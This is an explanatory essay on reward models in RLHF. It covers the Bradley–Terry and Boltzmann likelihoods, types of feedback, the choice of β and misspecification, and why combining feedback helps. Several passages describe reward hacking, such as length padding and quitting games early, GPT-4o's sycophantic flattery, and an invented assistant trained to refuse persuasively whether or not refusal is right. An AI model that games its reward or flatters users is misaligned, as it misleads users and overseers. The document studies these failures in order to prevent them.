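# Training reward models on several kinds of feedback: why practical uses of RLHF need it and what it demands

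## How RLHF turns human judgments into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. It is used for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour beforehand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss counts 0. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is much harder for a household robot or a car in busy traffic. For a chat assistant that should be clear, kind and correct all at once, it is nearly impossible. RLHF instead fits the rule to human judgments.

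In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of recordings of the agents' behaviour. Researchers then applied the method to language models, first for summarising and later for following instructions, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous.

The *policy* is the model or agent being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. The *reward model* is a separate model that scores outputs, and the policy learns to produce outputs that score higher.

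### The standard procedure

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) treats the recipe behind OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model as canonical. The first step is to train a base model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. Before this step, the model has been trained on web text and only continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. After this step, it replies "Paris".

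The next step is to collect comparisons, in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is usually far easier than writing a good one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down. Annotators also struggle to score single answers out of ten consistently, because they have nothing to compare each answer against, and one person's 7 is another's 5.

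On many annotation screens, annotators rate how much better the preferred response is, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Lambert notes that teams often discard this detail and train the reward model only on which response was preferred.

To get from wins and losses to scores, the procedure borrows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of the total:

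P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so write each strength as e^r, where the reward r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.4 and answer B a score of 1.4. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators pick A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. The prediction would be 50 in 100 if the difference were 0 and about 95 in 100 if it were 3.

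Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. In practice the training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the worked case the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The surprising choice also pulls harder on the scores: the slope of the loss is 0.73 for it, against 0.27 for the expected one. Those two pulls cancel exactly when people pick A 73% of the time. The size of a reward difference therefore comes out of how often people *disagree*, which is a slightly odd thing to build a reward on, but it works tolerably well. (A given pair of answers usually gets a single label, so in practice the model has to pool this information across similar pairs.)

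The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own. A response can also win a comparison without being good, because it may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

The reward model is normally a language model. Engineers take the instruction-tuned model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number, and train it on the comparisons. They usually make only one pass through the data because more passes risk overfitting.

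The last stage trains the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process tends to run off the rails, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the model the training began with:

maximise: average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

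KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model). Say the starting model would give some answer 1 time in 100 and the policy now gives it 1 time in 10. The ratio is 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the answer's reward. The penalty is largest for answers that the starting model would almost never have given. Raising λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

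Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026, but says in *Lecture 10* that training on automatically checked answers follows different practices.

These steps can be repeated. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a loop of showing people some behaviour, collecting their answers, refitting the reward model, training the policy, and starting again with the new behaviour. The repetition matters because a changed policy produces outputs unlike those in the old comparisons. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, using the logarithm of that same probability ratio as the reward. It is simpler to run but still assumes that one hidden score explains people's choices.

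### Reward hacking

A reward model only estimates what people want, and training strongly optimizes the policy to score highly on that estimate. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

Annotators in a hurry, for example, tend to pick the longer of two answers, so the reward model learns to add points for length. The policy then pads every reply, which raises its scores but leaves readers worse off. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among the real cases of such exploitation. Hand-written rewards can be exploited too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Learning the reward from people changes which flaws a policy can exploit, but doesn't prevent exploitation.

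Liu and colleagues explain why a reward model can pass its tests and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. The usual test measures how well the model predicts human choices on comparisons held back from training, but those comparisons come from the old policy. Optimisation shifts the new policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, especially those the reward model scores too highly. An error that is small on average in the test can therefore be large on the new policy's outputs.

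Researchers at Anthropic measured the effect in 2022, in an experiment that Lambert recounts. They split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and used the other as an independent check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward no longer carried over to the check. This method is good at detecting accidental errors but much weaker at detecting habits the annotators share, because both halves came from the same collection. If the annotators all like long answers, both reward models will score such answers higher, and the check will show no problem as the policy's answers get longer.

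Such habits reach real products. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert explains that preference data can put too much weight on sounding supportive and too little on being accurate. He regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the target is always a learned model of human preferences, not the preferences themselves. The drift penalty limits how far the policy can move into areas where the reward model is unreliable, but it doesn't distinguish harmful departures from useful ones.

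### RLHF in current practice

Developers no longer train leading models in three neat stages. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything after the initial training on web text. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek-R1's final training stage combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert writes that by 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models and then distilling them into one, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

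Checkable rewards have not replaced human preferences. Liu and colleagues call the two complementary, because a program can verify a sum or run code but can't easily judge helpfulness or tone. Even the plain InstructGPT recipe, which people usually describe as learning from comparisons, relied on demonstrations to get started.

### The main types of feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues define a feedback type as a kind of interaction in which a person conveys information about their preferences. Comparisons are only one type. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface for collecting ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions. Kaufmann and colleagues also cover stops and social reactions.

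| Type | From a chat assistant | From a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | An annotator gives one answer 4 points out of 5 | A supervisor marks one grasp as good or bad |
| Comparison | An annotator picks the better of two answers | A person watches two clips of the robot moving and picks one |
| Demonstration | A writer composes the answer that the assistant should give | An operator steers the arm through the whole task |
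| Correction | An editor rewrites the faulty paragraph of a draft | A person pushes the arm into the correct position |
| Description | A user asks for short answers with a source for each claim | An owner explains that full cups must stay upright |
| Stop | A user hits the stop button halfway through an answer | A bystander presses the emergency stop |
| Reaction | A user copies the answer into a document | A person flinches as the arm comes near |

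The boundaries are not sharp, and the two groups draw them differently. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish between corrections made while the robot is still moving and repairs made afterwards. Only the latter leave a complete record of the uncorrected attempt. They treat demonstrations as a starting point rather than as feedback proper, since people usually supply them before training and not in response to what the agent does. They class stops as supplementary and advise against learning a reward from stops alone, because emergency stops are rare and mark a movement as bad without showing what the robot should have done.

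More useful than the labels, perhaps, are the six properties by which Kaufmann and colleagues tell the types apart, adapting an earlier scheme by Metz and colleagues:

- how many pieces of behaviour the person judges at once (one for a rating, two or more for a comparison)
- whether the person watches, acts, or shares control with the machine
- how large a stretch of behaviour the judgment covers, from a single step to a whole episode
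- whether it concerns the behaviour itself or some abstract feature of it, such as speed
- whether the person means to give feedback at all
- what the person intends by it: to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or simply to get on with their own business

Each type of feedback has trade-offs. Judgments of single steps are easy to learn from but tedious to give. Judging a whole episode gives the person more context but makes it harder to tell which actions led to the judgment. Choosing between two clips takes less skill than demonstrating a task, but a demonstration contains far more information. Feedback that people give unintentionally, such as by copying an answer or flinching, is plentiful but hard to interpret. It is a separate problem to turn each type into a statement about the reward, as the Bradley–Terry formula does for comparisons.

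### Types, sources and people who want different things

Writers on RLHF use "heterogeneous" or "diverse" feedback for three quite different things, and mixing them up causes real confusion.

Feedback can differ in type, as in the table. The same annotator can rate an answer, rewrite it, or compare it with another. Feedback can also differ in source, meaning who or what supplies the judgment. A paid annotator, a user of the product and a second language model can all make the same comparison between two answers, and in some domains a test program can too. Metz and colleagues open their paper by calling for reward models that learn from "diverse sources of human feedback", but their interface mostly varies the type.

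Annotators can also want different things. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether to quit a job. Half the annotators prefer a blunt recommendation and half prefer a few gentle questions, and all of them are attentive and sure of their choice. The type and source of the feedback are the same, and the comparisons split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split gives a reward difference of 0, just as it would if nobody cared either way. Collecting ratings as well might show that people feel strongly, but it would not settle whose wishes the assistant should follow.

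Liu and colleagues use "heterogeneous feedback" mainly in this last sense, although they also include annotators who differ only in attention or expertise. They ask whether a reward model should aim at the average person, a subgroup or each individual, and point to PRISM, a dataset designed to study such variation, which contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The question of whom a reward model should serve has its own literature.

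The subject here is the types and sources of feedback, but differences in what people want also matter because a change of source usually changes who gives the feedback. A company that moves from paid annotators to its own users gets a new kind of signal from people who want different things.

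## What each type of feedback says about the reward

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only comparisons. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a general method that also works for most other types of feedback. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice among several options, and assume the person is more likely to choose an option the higher it scores on the reward they have in mind. A comparison, a shove and a press of the stop button are then all evidence about the same hidden reward.

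### Feedback as a choice

To use the recipe, a researcher first lists the options, including ones that nobody spelled out. Someone who switches a robot off could also have left it running. The researcher then works out which behaviour each option stands for, because a reward scores behaviour and can't score a button press. Jeon and colleagues do this for about ten types, including these:

| What the person did | What they could have done instead | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
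|---|---|---|
| Picked clip A | Picked clip B | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrated a route | Taken any other route | The route itself |
| Pushed the arm | Pushed it further, or elsewhere | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switched the robot off | Left it running | The route so far, then standing still |
| Said "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Any route that keeps off the rug |
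| Never walked on a carpet | Walked on it | The past routes that would leave the carpet clean |

The probability of a choice is then

P(choice) = e^(β × reward of the choice) / sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options

This is a *Boltzmann* choice. Its *rationality parameter*, β, measures how closely the person's feedback follows the reward. With two options and β at 1, the choice probabilities again follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the person takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β at 3, they take the best route 95% of the time, and with β at 0.1, only 37% of the time, barely better than chance.

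Listing the options the person could have chosen matters most when the feedback is language. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still forever. But a person who wanted that could have said "stay where you are", so under the formula, their not saying it is evidence against standing still.

Jeon and colleagues show that if we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a decent reason to start with the formula, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

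The formula gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed feedback if a given reward function were the true one. The odds of one candidate reward against another after seeing the feedback are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a choice among everything the demonstrator could have done. A comparison shows one clip beating another, whereas a demonstration in a maze with a thousand routes shows one route beating 999. Unfortunately the sum in the formula then has a thousand terms, and for written answers it has more terms than any computer could add up. People also can't pick a whole route in advance if the floor is slippery, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out. They therefore treat a demonstration as a series of smaller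 choices, one per step, as do Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method that learns from four types of feedback together:

P(demonstration) = product over all steps of [ e^(β × Q(step taken)) / sum of e^(β × Q(step)) over the possible steps ]

Q is the total reward from taking a step and acting as well as possible afterwards. If someone turns left at a junction where Q is 5 for left and 4 for right, that turn contributes a factor of 0.73 to the likelihood of their choices when β = 1.

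Demonstrations give a lot of information about the route the person took and very little about places the person never went. Even unlimited demonstrations leave some of the reward undetermined, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what remains ambiguous. For example, adding 5 points to a robot vacuum's reward whenever it enters the hallway and subtracting 5 whenever it leaves doesn't change the total for any route through the hallway, so a good demonstrator behaves the same under both rewards. (Future rewards usually count for slightly less, which requires a small adjustment.) Demonstrations also can't reveal whether some reward has moved from an action's unlucky outcomes to its lucky ones, as long as the action's average stays the same.

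Neither gap does any harm while the robot stays where it learned, because the best policy is the same. But the average changes in a home where those outcomes have different odds, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then be wrong by any amount.

Demonstrations also ask the most of people, who have to do the task themselves.

### Ratings

The standard formula for ratings is the *ordered logit*. It assumes that an annotator forms a rough sense of an answer's quality, equal to the reward plus some noise, and reports the grade whose band it falls in. The boundaries between the bands are *cutpoints*, written ψ:

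P(grade k) = F(ψ_k − r) − F(ψ_(k−1) − r)

F is the same S-shaped logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The lowest band extends down to minus infinity and the highest up to plus infinity. If the grades are bad, fair and good, the cutpoints are 0 and 2, and an answer's reward is 1, the formula gives a 27% chance of bad, 46% of fair and 27% of good. The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, since an annotator may give a fourth star easily and a fifth almost never. For this reason, Baur and colleagues treat ratings as ordered categories rather than direct measurements of reward.

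A rating shows where an answer's reward falls relative to the annotator's boundaries between ratings. It doesn't show which of two answers with the same rating is better, or where the boundaries are. Adding 100 to every reward and every boundary doesn't change the predictions, so ratings give an absolute level only if someone sets or estimates the boundaries.

The boundaries between ratings also move. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did relative to what they expected. On that account, a thumbs-up is a comparison with the answer the rater expected, which nobody wrote down. As an assistant improves and its users expect more, the same answer could drop from "good" to "fair". Boundaries also differ between raters, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits one set of cutpoints for people and another for language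 models that grade the same answers.

Rating one answer is quicker than comparing two, because the annotator has less to read. Some of the time saved goes to calibration, because a team needs enough ratings from each annotator to tell whether low ratings come from a harsh annotator or from bad answers.

### Stops

Baur and colleagues model a stop as a *hazard*, which is the chance that a supervisor who hasn't yet intervened does so at this step. The hazard grows with the errors so far:

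hazard at step τ = 1 − e^(−κ × accumulated error)

accumulated error = sum over steps t up to τ of ρ^(τ−t) × (Q of the best step − Q of the step taken)

The strictness κ is high for an unforgiving supervisor. The memory ρ lies between 0 and 1, and old errors fade when ρ is below 1. Suppose every step falls 0.5 short of the best one, κ is 0.2 and ρ is 1. The hazard is about 10% at the first step, 18% at the second and 26% at the third. The probability that the supervisor holds off twice and then stops the robot at the third step is 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.26, or about 19%.

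A run that nobody stops is also evidence about the reward, provided someone was watching. Its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of not stopping it at each step. The formula gives a flawless run a hazard of zero, so a single accidental press during one would rule out the true reward. Anyone using the formula on real people would want to add a small probability of accidental presses.

Ghosal and colleagues instead assume that the person can see the robot's planned route and chooses the best moment to stop the robot, with the usual Boltzmann noise. Depending on the formula, the same stop can therefore be evidence that the last few steps were bad or that the next few will be.

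Stopping a run marks it as bad but doesn't show which step went wrong. Pressing the button takes no skill, but somebody has to watch the whole run, and in the hazard model the bad behaviour has to happen before the stop.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a model has written two answers, A and B, to one prompt, and there are two hypotheses about their rewards. Under H1, A has a reward of 2 and B has 1. Under H2, A has −1 and B has −2. If a reward above 0 means that an answer is good enough to send, then both answers are good enough under H1 and neither is under H2.

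The difference between A and B is 1 under both hypotheses, so both predict that annotators pick A 73% of the time, and no number of comparisons would change the odds between H1 and H2. Statisticians usually handle this with a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero, which turns both hypotheses into 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

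Asking *how much* better A is doesn't show how good either answer is on its own. The datasets in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) use seven grades, from significantly worse to significantly better, but each grade still describes the difference between two answers. The formulas above for demonstrations and for Baur and colleagues' stops have the same limitation, because they depend only on differences between options.

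Now let an annotator rate A on its own as acceptable or unacceptable, with the cutpoint at 0. The probability of "acceptable" is σ(2) = 0.88 under H1 and σ(−1) = 0.27 under H2. Starting from even odds,

P(H1 | A rated acceptable) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 77%

This one rating provides evidence about H1 that even a million comparisons couldn't. If the same annotator independently rates B acceptable too, the probability of H1 rises to about 95%. If they had rated A unacceptable, it would have dropped to about 14%.

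The result depends on the cutpoint. If a lenient annotator passes anything above −2, the probability of an "acceptable" label is 0.98 under H1 and 0.73 under H2, so the label should raise the probability of H1 only to 57%. A team that assumed a cutpoint of 0 would be much too confident in H1.

Comparisons can also determine the level of the reward if one option has a known value. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with exactly Boltzmann noise determine the reward of every possible step if people compare all kinds of fragments of behaviour, including single steps and *empty* fragments. An empty fragment has a total reward of 0, so a comparison with it works much like the rating above. When people compare two whole answers to the same prompt, neither answer has a known reward, so the comparison doesn't determine the level.

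How much comparisons reveal about the reward also depends on the noise in people's choices. If people never made mistakes, comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, knowing that X beats Y and Y beats Z doesn't settle whether a coin toss between X and Z is better than getting Y for certain.

### When the missing level matters

The difference between the two hypotheses doesn't matter for ranking answers to one prompt, since A beats B under both. It also doesn't matter for the usual policy training. Adding 3 to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises every policy's average reward for that prompt by 3, so the best policy stays the same.

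The reward's level matters a lot when a system has to decide whether to answer at all. A customer-service bot should send A under H1, but under H2 it should decline or pass the question to a person. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get the level by giving annotators an *outside option* with reward 0, which lets them reject every answer on the screen. With one answer on the screen, the probability of accepting it is σ(r), which is the rating formula with a cutpoint at 0.

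A small simulation with film reviews tested the idea, using a sentiment classifier with added noise in place of annotators. A small language model wrote one or more continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best. The number of bad continuations that the reward model picked and scored above 0 rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. The more bad candidates there are, the likelier the reward model is to badly overrate one, so a system that picks the best of many needs a threshold some margin above 0. Generating the 32 candidates in two batches of 16, and raising the threshold above 0 as the number of candidates grew, cut the 210 to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

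Teams can easily throw away the information in rejections. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for "neither response is valid" and that its makers dropped those examples when they cleaned the data. Halving the number of rejections to balance a dataset also does harm. By Rho and Lee's formula, it adds log 2, or about 0.7, to every estimated reward, which would push some unacceptable answers above 0.

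Any fixed threshold raises the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward scores need a separate calibration step before anyone uses them to block unsafe answers or route questions between models.

Comparisons across prompts are the other difficult case. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. If an answer to a tax question scores 2.4 and a poem scores 1.1, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. The same network produces both scores, but the annotators' comparisons don't directly justify comparing them. An outside option only partly solves this. Rho and Lee argue that people demand more of a factual answer than of a poem, so their reward measures how far an answer exceeds the standard for its own prompt.

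### Multiplying the evidence

If pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is given, the likelihood of all of them together is simply the product of their separate likelihoods. Each type keeps its own formula and its own β. To see what the product adds, take a third hypothesis, H3, under which both answers are good but B is the better one:

| | H1 (A = 2, B = 1) | H2 (A = −1, B = −2) | H3 (A = 1, B = 2) |
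|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator prefers A to B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Annotator rates A acceptable | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability afterwards, from equal odds | 62% | 19% | 19% |

The comparison is evidence against H3, and the rating is evidence against H2. Neither alone would have raised the probability of H1 above 50%. In training, the product becomes a sum of logarithms, and the noise settings determine how much weight a rating gets relative to a comparison, so nobody has to set it by hand.

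Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if each of two sources resolves some ambiguity about the reward that the other leaves, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But most of the sources they studied leave rather similar ambiguities within a single environment, so adding a second type of feedback isn't guaranteed to help. Data from a second environment may help more.

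The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If ten annotators rate A acceptable, the product multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by about 3.3 ten times, to about 140,000 to 1. That is justified if the annotators judged separately and erred for unrelated reasons. If the same confident tone misled them all, the ten ratings provide little more evidence than one. Errors can also be shared across types of feedback, because an annotator who misreads a question may well pick the wrong answer, rate it highly and then rewrite the other one to match it.

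Errors can be correlated even when they come from models rather than people. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal combined several reward models to reduce reward hacking. Hacking decreased, but some kinds persisted because all the models made similar mistakes.

The simple product also doesn't account for why a person gave one type of feedback and not another. Jeon and colleagues observe that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. They propose modeling the choice of feedback type as well. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with users who react to some answers and ignore the rest.

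### Estimating β for each type

When a model uses only one type of feedback, β just sets the units of the reward, because halving β and doubling every reward leaves every probability the same. If two types share one reward, the ratio of their βs determines how much weight each gets. A demonstrator struggling with an awkward joystick should get less weight than an annotator choosing between two clips, so the two need different βs.

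Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a good estimate of β helps. Their simulated people gave feedback about routes through small grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. In a calibration phase, the researchers collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, and measured how much true reward a robot would lose by acting on the inferred reward.

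The fitted β did about as well as the true value. The default of 1, which much earlier work had used, did clearly worse when the feedback was very noisy.

Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and the annotator mistakenly picks B. With β set to 1, that mistake has a probability of 0.27 under the true reward. With β set to 5, the probability is 0.007, about 40 times lower, so a single mistake is much stronger evidence against the true reward. Setting β too low mostly leaves the robot less certain about the reward than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits best, or ties for best, at any β. They advise choosing a lower β when in doubt.

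β also changes which type is worth asking for. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on the person. Demonstrations were more informative from careful people, and comparisons were more informative from erratic ones, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator can wander into any of a huge number of uninformative routes, whereas a comparison offers only two options and the researcher can make sure that both are useful.

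In a study with seven real people, the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which type of feedback to ask for. Seven people on a toy task is weak evidence, and the method requires people to act on a reward they are given, which is hard to arrange for something like tact. The researchers also didn't account for the time and effort each query takes, so their results wouldn't show that a demonstration twice as informative as a comparison is a poor choice if it takes ten times as long.

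### When people aren't noisily rational

Boltzmann choosers make random mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases and fitted β as before, which amounts to treating the bias as noise. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they overrated the chance of good outcomes. In many cases it did much worse than a method that was given the bias.

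*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid who walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one further off. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice wrongly concludes that the far reward can't be much bigger, while a robot that knew about the short-sightedness could allow for it. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about people did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

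A robot generally can't learn both a person's bias and their reward from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it produce the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right one. For example, a person who walks past a cake may dislike cake or may not have noticed it. The paper proposes collecting some behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, much like the calibration phase above.

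Theoretical results on how much error is acceptable in a model of human behaviour are mixed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error, while the assumption that people act perfectly is robust to none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. That result assumes unlimited demonstrations and no other type of feedback, in which case β only sets the reward's units. It is consistent with the findings of Ghosal and colleagues, whose robots had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of about a thousand candidate rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a wide class of models is not robust to any error in some other parameters,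 such as how heavily people discount the future.

Combining several types of feedback may reduce the harm done by wrong assumptions about the noise in one of them. In simulated grid worlds, Baur and colleagues gave their method the wrong noise settings for one type at a time. With four types in use, the method kept at least 90% of its performance when the settings were wrong for comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they were wrong for demonstrations, the type it relied on most.

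Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a nearly correct model of people can still yield a badly wrong reward. Their first theorem proves that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward the robot still gets badly wrong. This person is contrived, however, and behaves oddly at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

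The second theorem excludes such people by assuming, roughly, that once an action starts to become less attractive as some part of the reward grows, it never becomes more attractive as that part grows further. The average squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Experiments with simulated biases, and with real people's demonstrations in a lunar-landing game, agreed with this result. But the assumption can fail even in simple navigation tasks. Both theorems also assume that a perfect model of the person would identify a single reward, whereas demonstrations are often consistent with several.

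## The argument that practical use needs more than one kind of feedback

Different types of feedback determine different parts of the reward, but that alone may not convince a company with a working product to pay for more than one. Metz and colleagues call diverse feedback crucial for practical applications and give three reasons. One source can correct biases in another, a team can match the type to the task and the person, and the system can choose which type to request next. These reasons show that using several kinds of feedback has advantages, but not that it is necessary.

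An argument for the need has to run roughly like this:

1. A deployed system has to meet requirements that any single kind of feedback observes badly, such as correctness, rare harms and lasting usefulness.
2. Other kinds observe those requirements at a bearable cost.
3. The different kinds don't all make the same errors.
4. A team can combine them without the worst kind dominating the result.

"Kind" could mean a new type or a new source here, and a good part of the disagreement turns on which.

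### An invalid refund

Take an invented billing assistant that can issue refunds itself. The company refunds annual plans within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes that they bought a plan "a few weeks ago" and want their $120 back. The account shows that they bought it 45 days ago, so the assistant must refuse. Here are three replies it could send:

| Reply | Customer's reaction | Annotator's ranking | Policy check |
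|---|---|---|---|
| A: apologises and refunds the $120 | Thumbs-up | 2nd | Fail |
| B: "Request denied." | Thumbs-down | 3rd | Pass |
| C: refuses, gives the purchase date and the 30-day limit, offers to stop the next renewal | Thumbs-down | 1st | Pass |

The annotator compares the replies in pairs and sees the conversation and the written policy, but not the account. The policy check is a program that looks up the purchase date and fails any reply that issues a refund too late.

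If the company trained the assistant on customers' reactions alone, it would learn to refund anyone who asks. With the policy check alone, it would stop issuing invalid refunds, but B and C get the same score, so it would have no reason to explain anything. (An assistant that refused every refund would pass too, unless the check also caught wrongful refusals.)

The annotator's comparisons rightly put C first, but the annotator chose it for its clear and plausible explanation and couldn't see whether the date was right. If the customer had bought the plan 20 days ago, the same refusal with a false date would have looked just as convincing. Training on comparisons alone would teach the assistant to refuse persuasively, whether or not it should refuse.

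The check rules out A, and the comparisons rank C above B. The customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down adds nothing here and could do harm. The customer's later behavior may be more useful. If they come back two days later with the same question, they probably didn't understand the explanation, which neither the annotator nor the check could have detected.

### What one kind of feedback misses

The annotator's choice of C illustrates a general problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a comparison label records which answer was preferred but not which quality decided the preference. The paper argues that Bradley–Terry reward models therefore suit only surface qualities that matter in every context, such as style, politeness and detail.

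Comparisons also leave out how much a win matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first model's improvement is worth far more.

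The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of an improvement from how often people disagree about it. Nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, and a correctly spelled sentence to a misspelled one, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same reward difference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the model that a developer would most prefer.

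Such trade-offs do occur in training. When 100 held-out comparisons were tracked through a run of direct preference optimization, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended up with a higher loss than they started with. Nothing in the data showed whether those were the prompts that mattered.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgments, and the annotators reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. This suggests the amounts aren't just noise, but the first model had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of data it had to predict, and the annotators never actually paid anything.

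The theorem supports the first premise less than it seems to, because Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, willingness to pay identifies the best model on its own. This supports using a better kind of feedback, not several kinds. The result also assumes that annotators know what an improvement is worth, but annotators who can't recognize a medical error, for example, won't pay to have it fixed.

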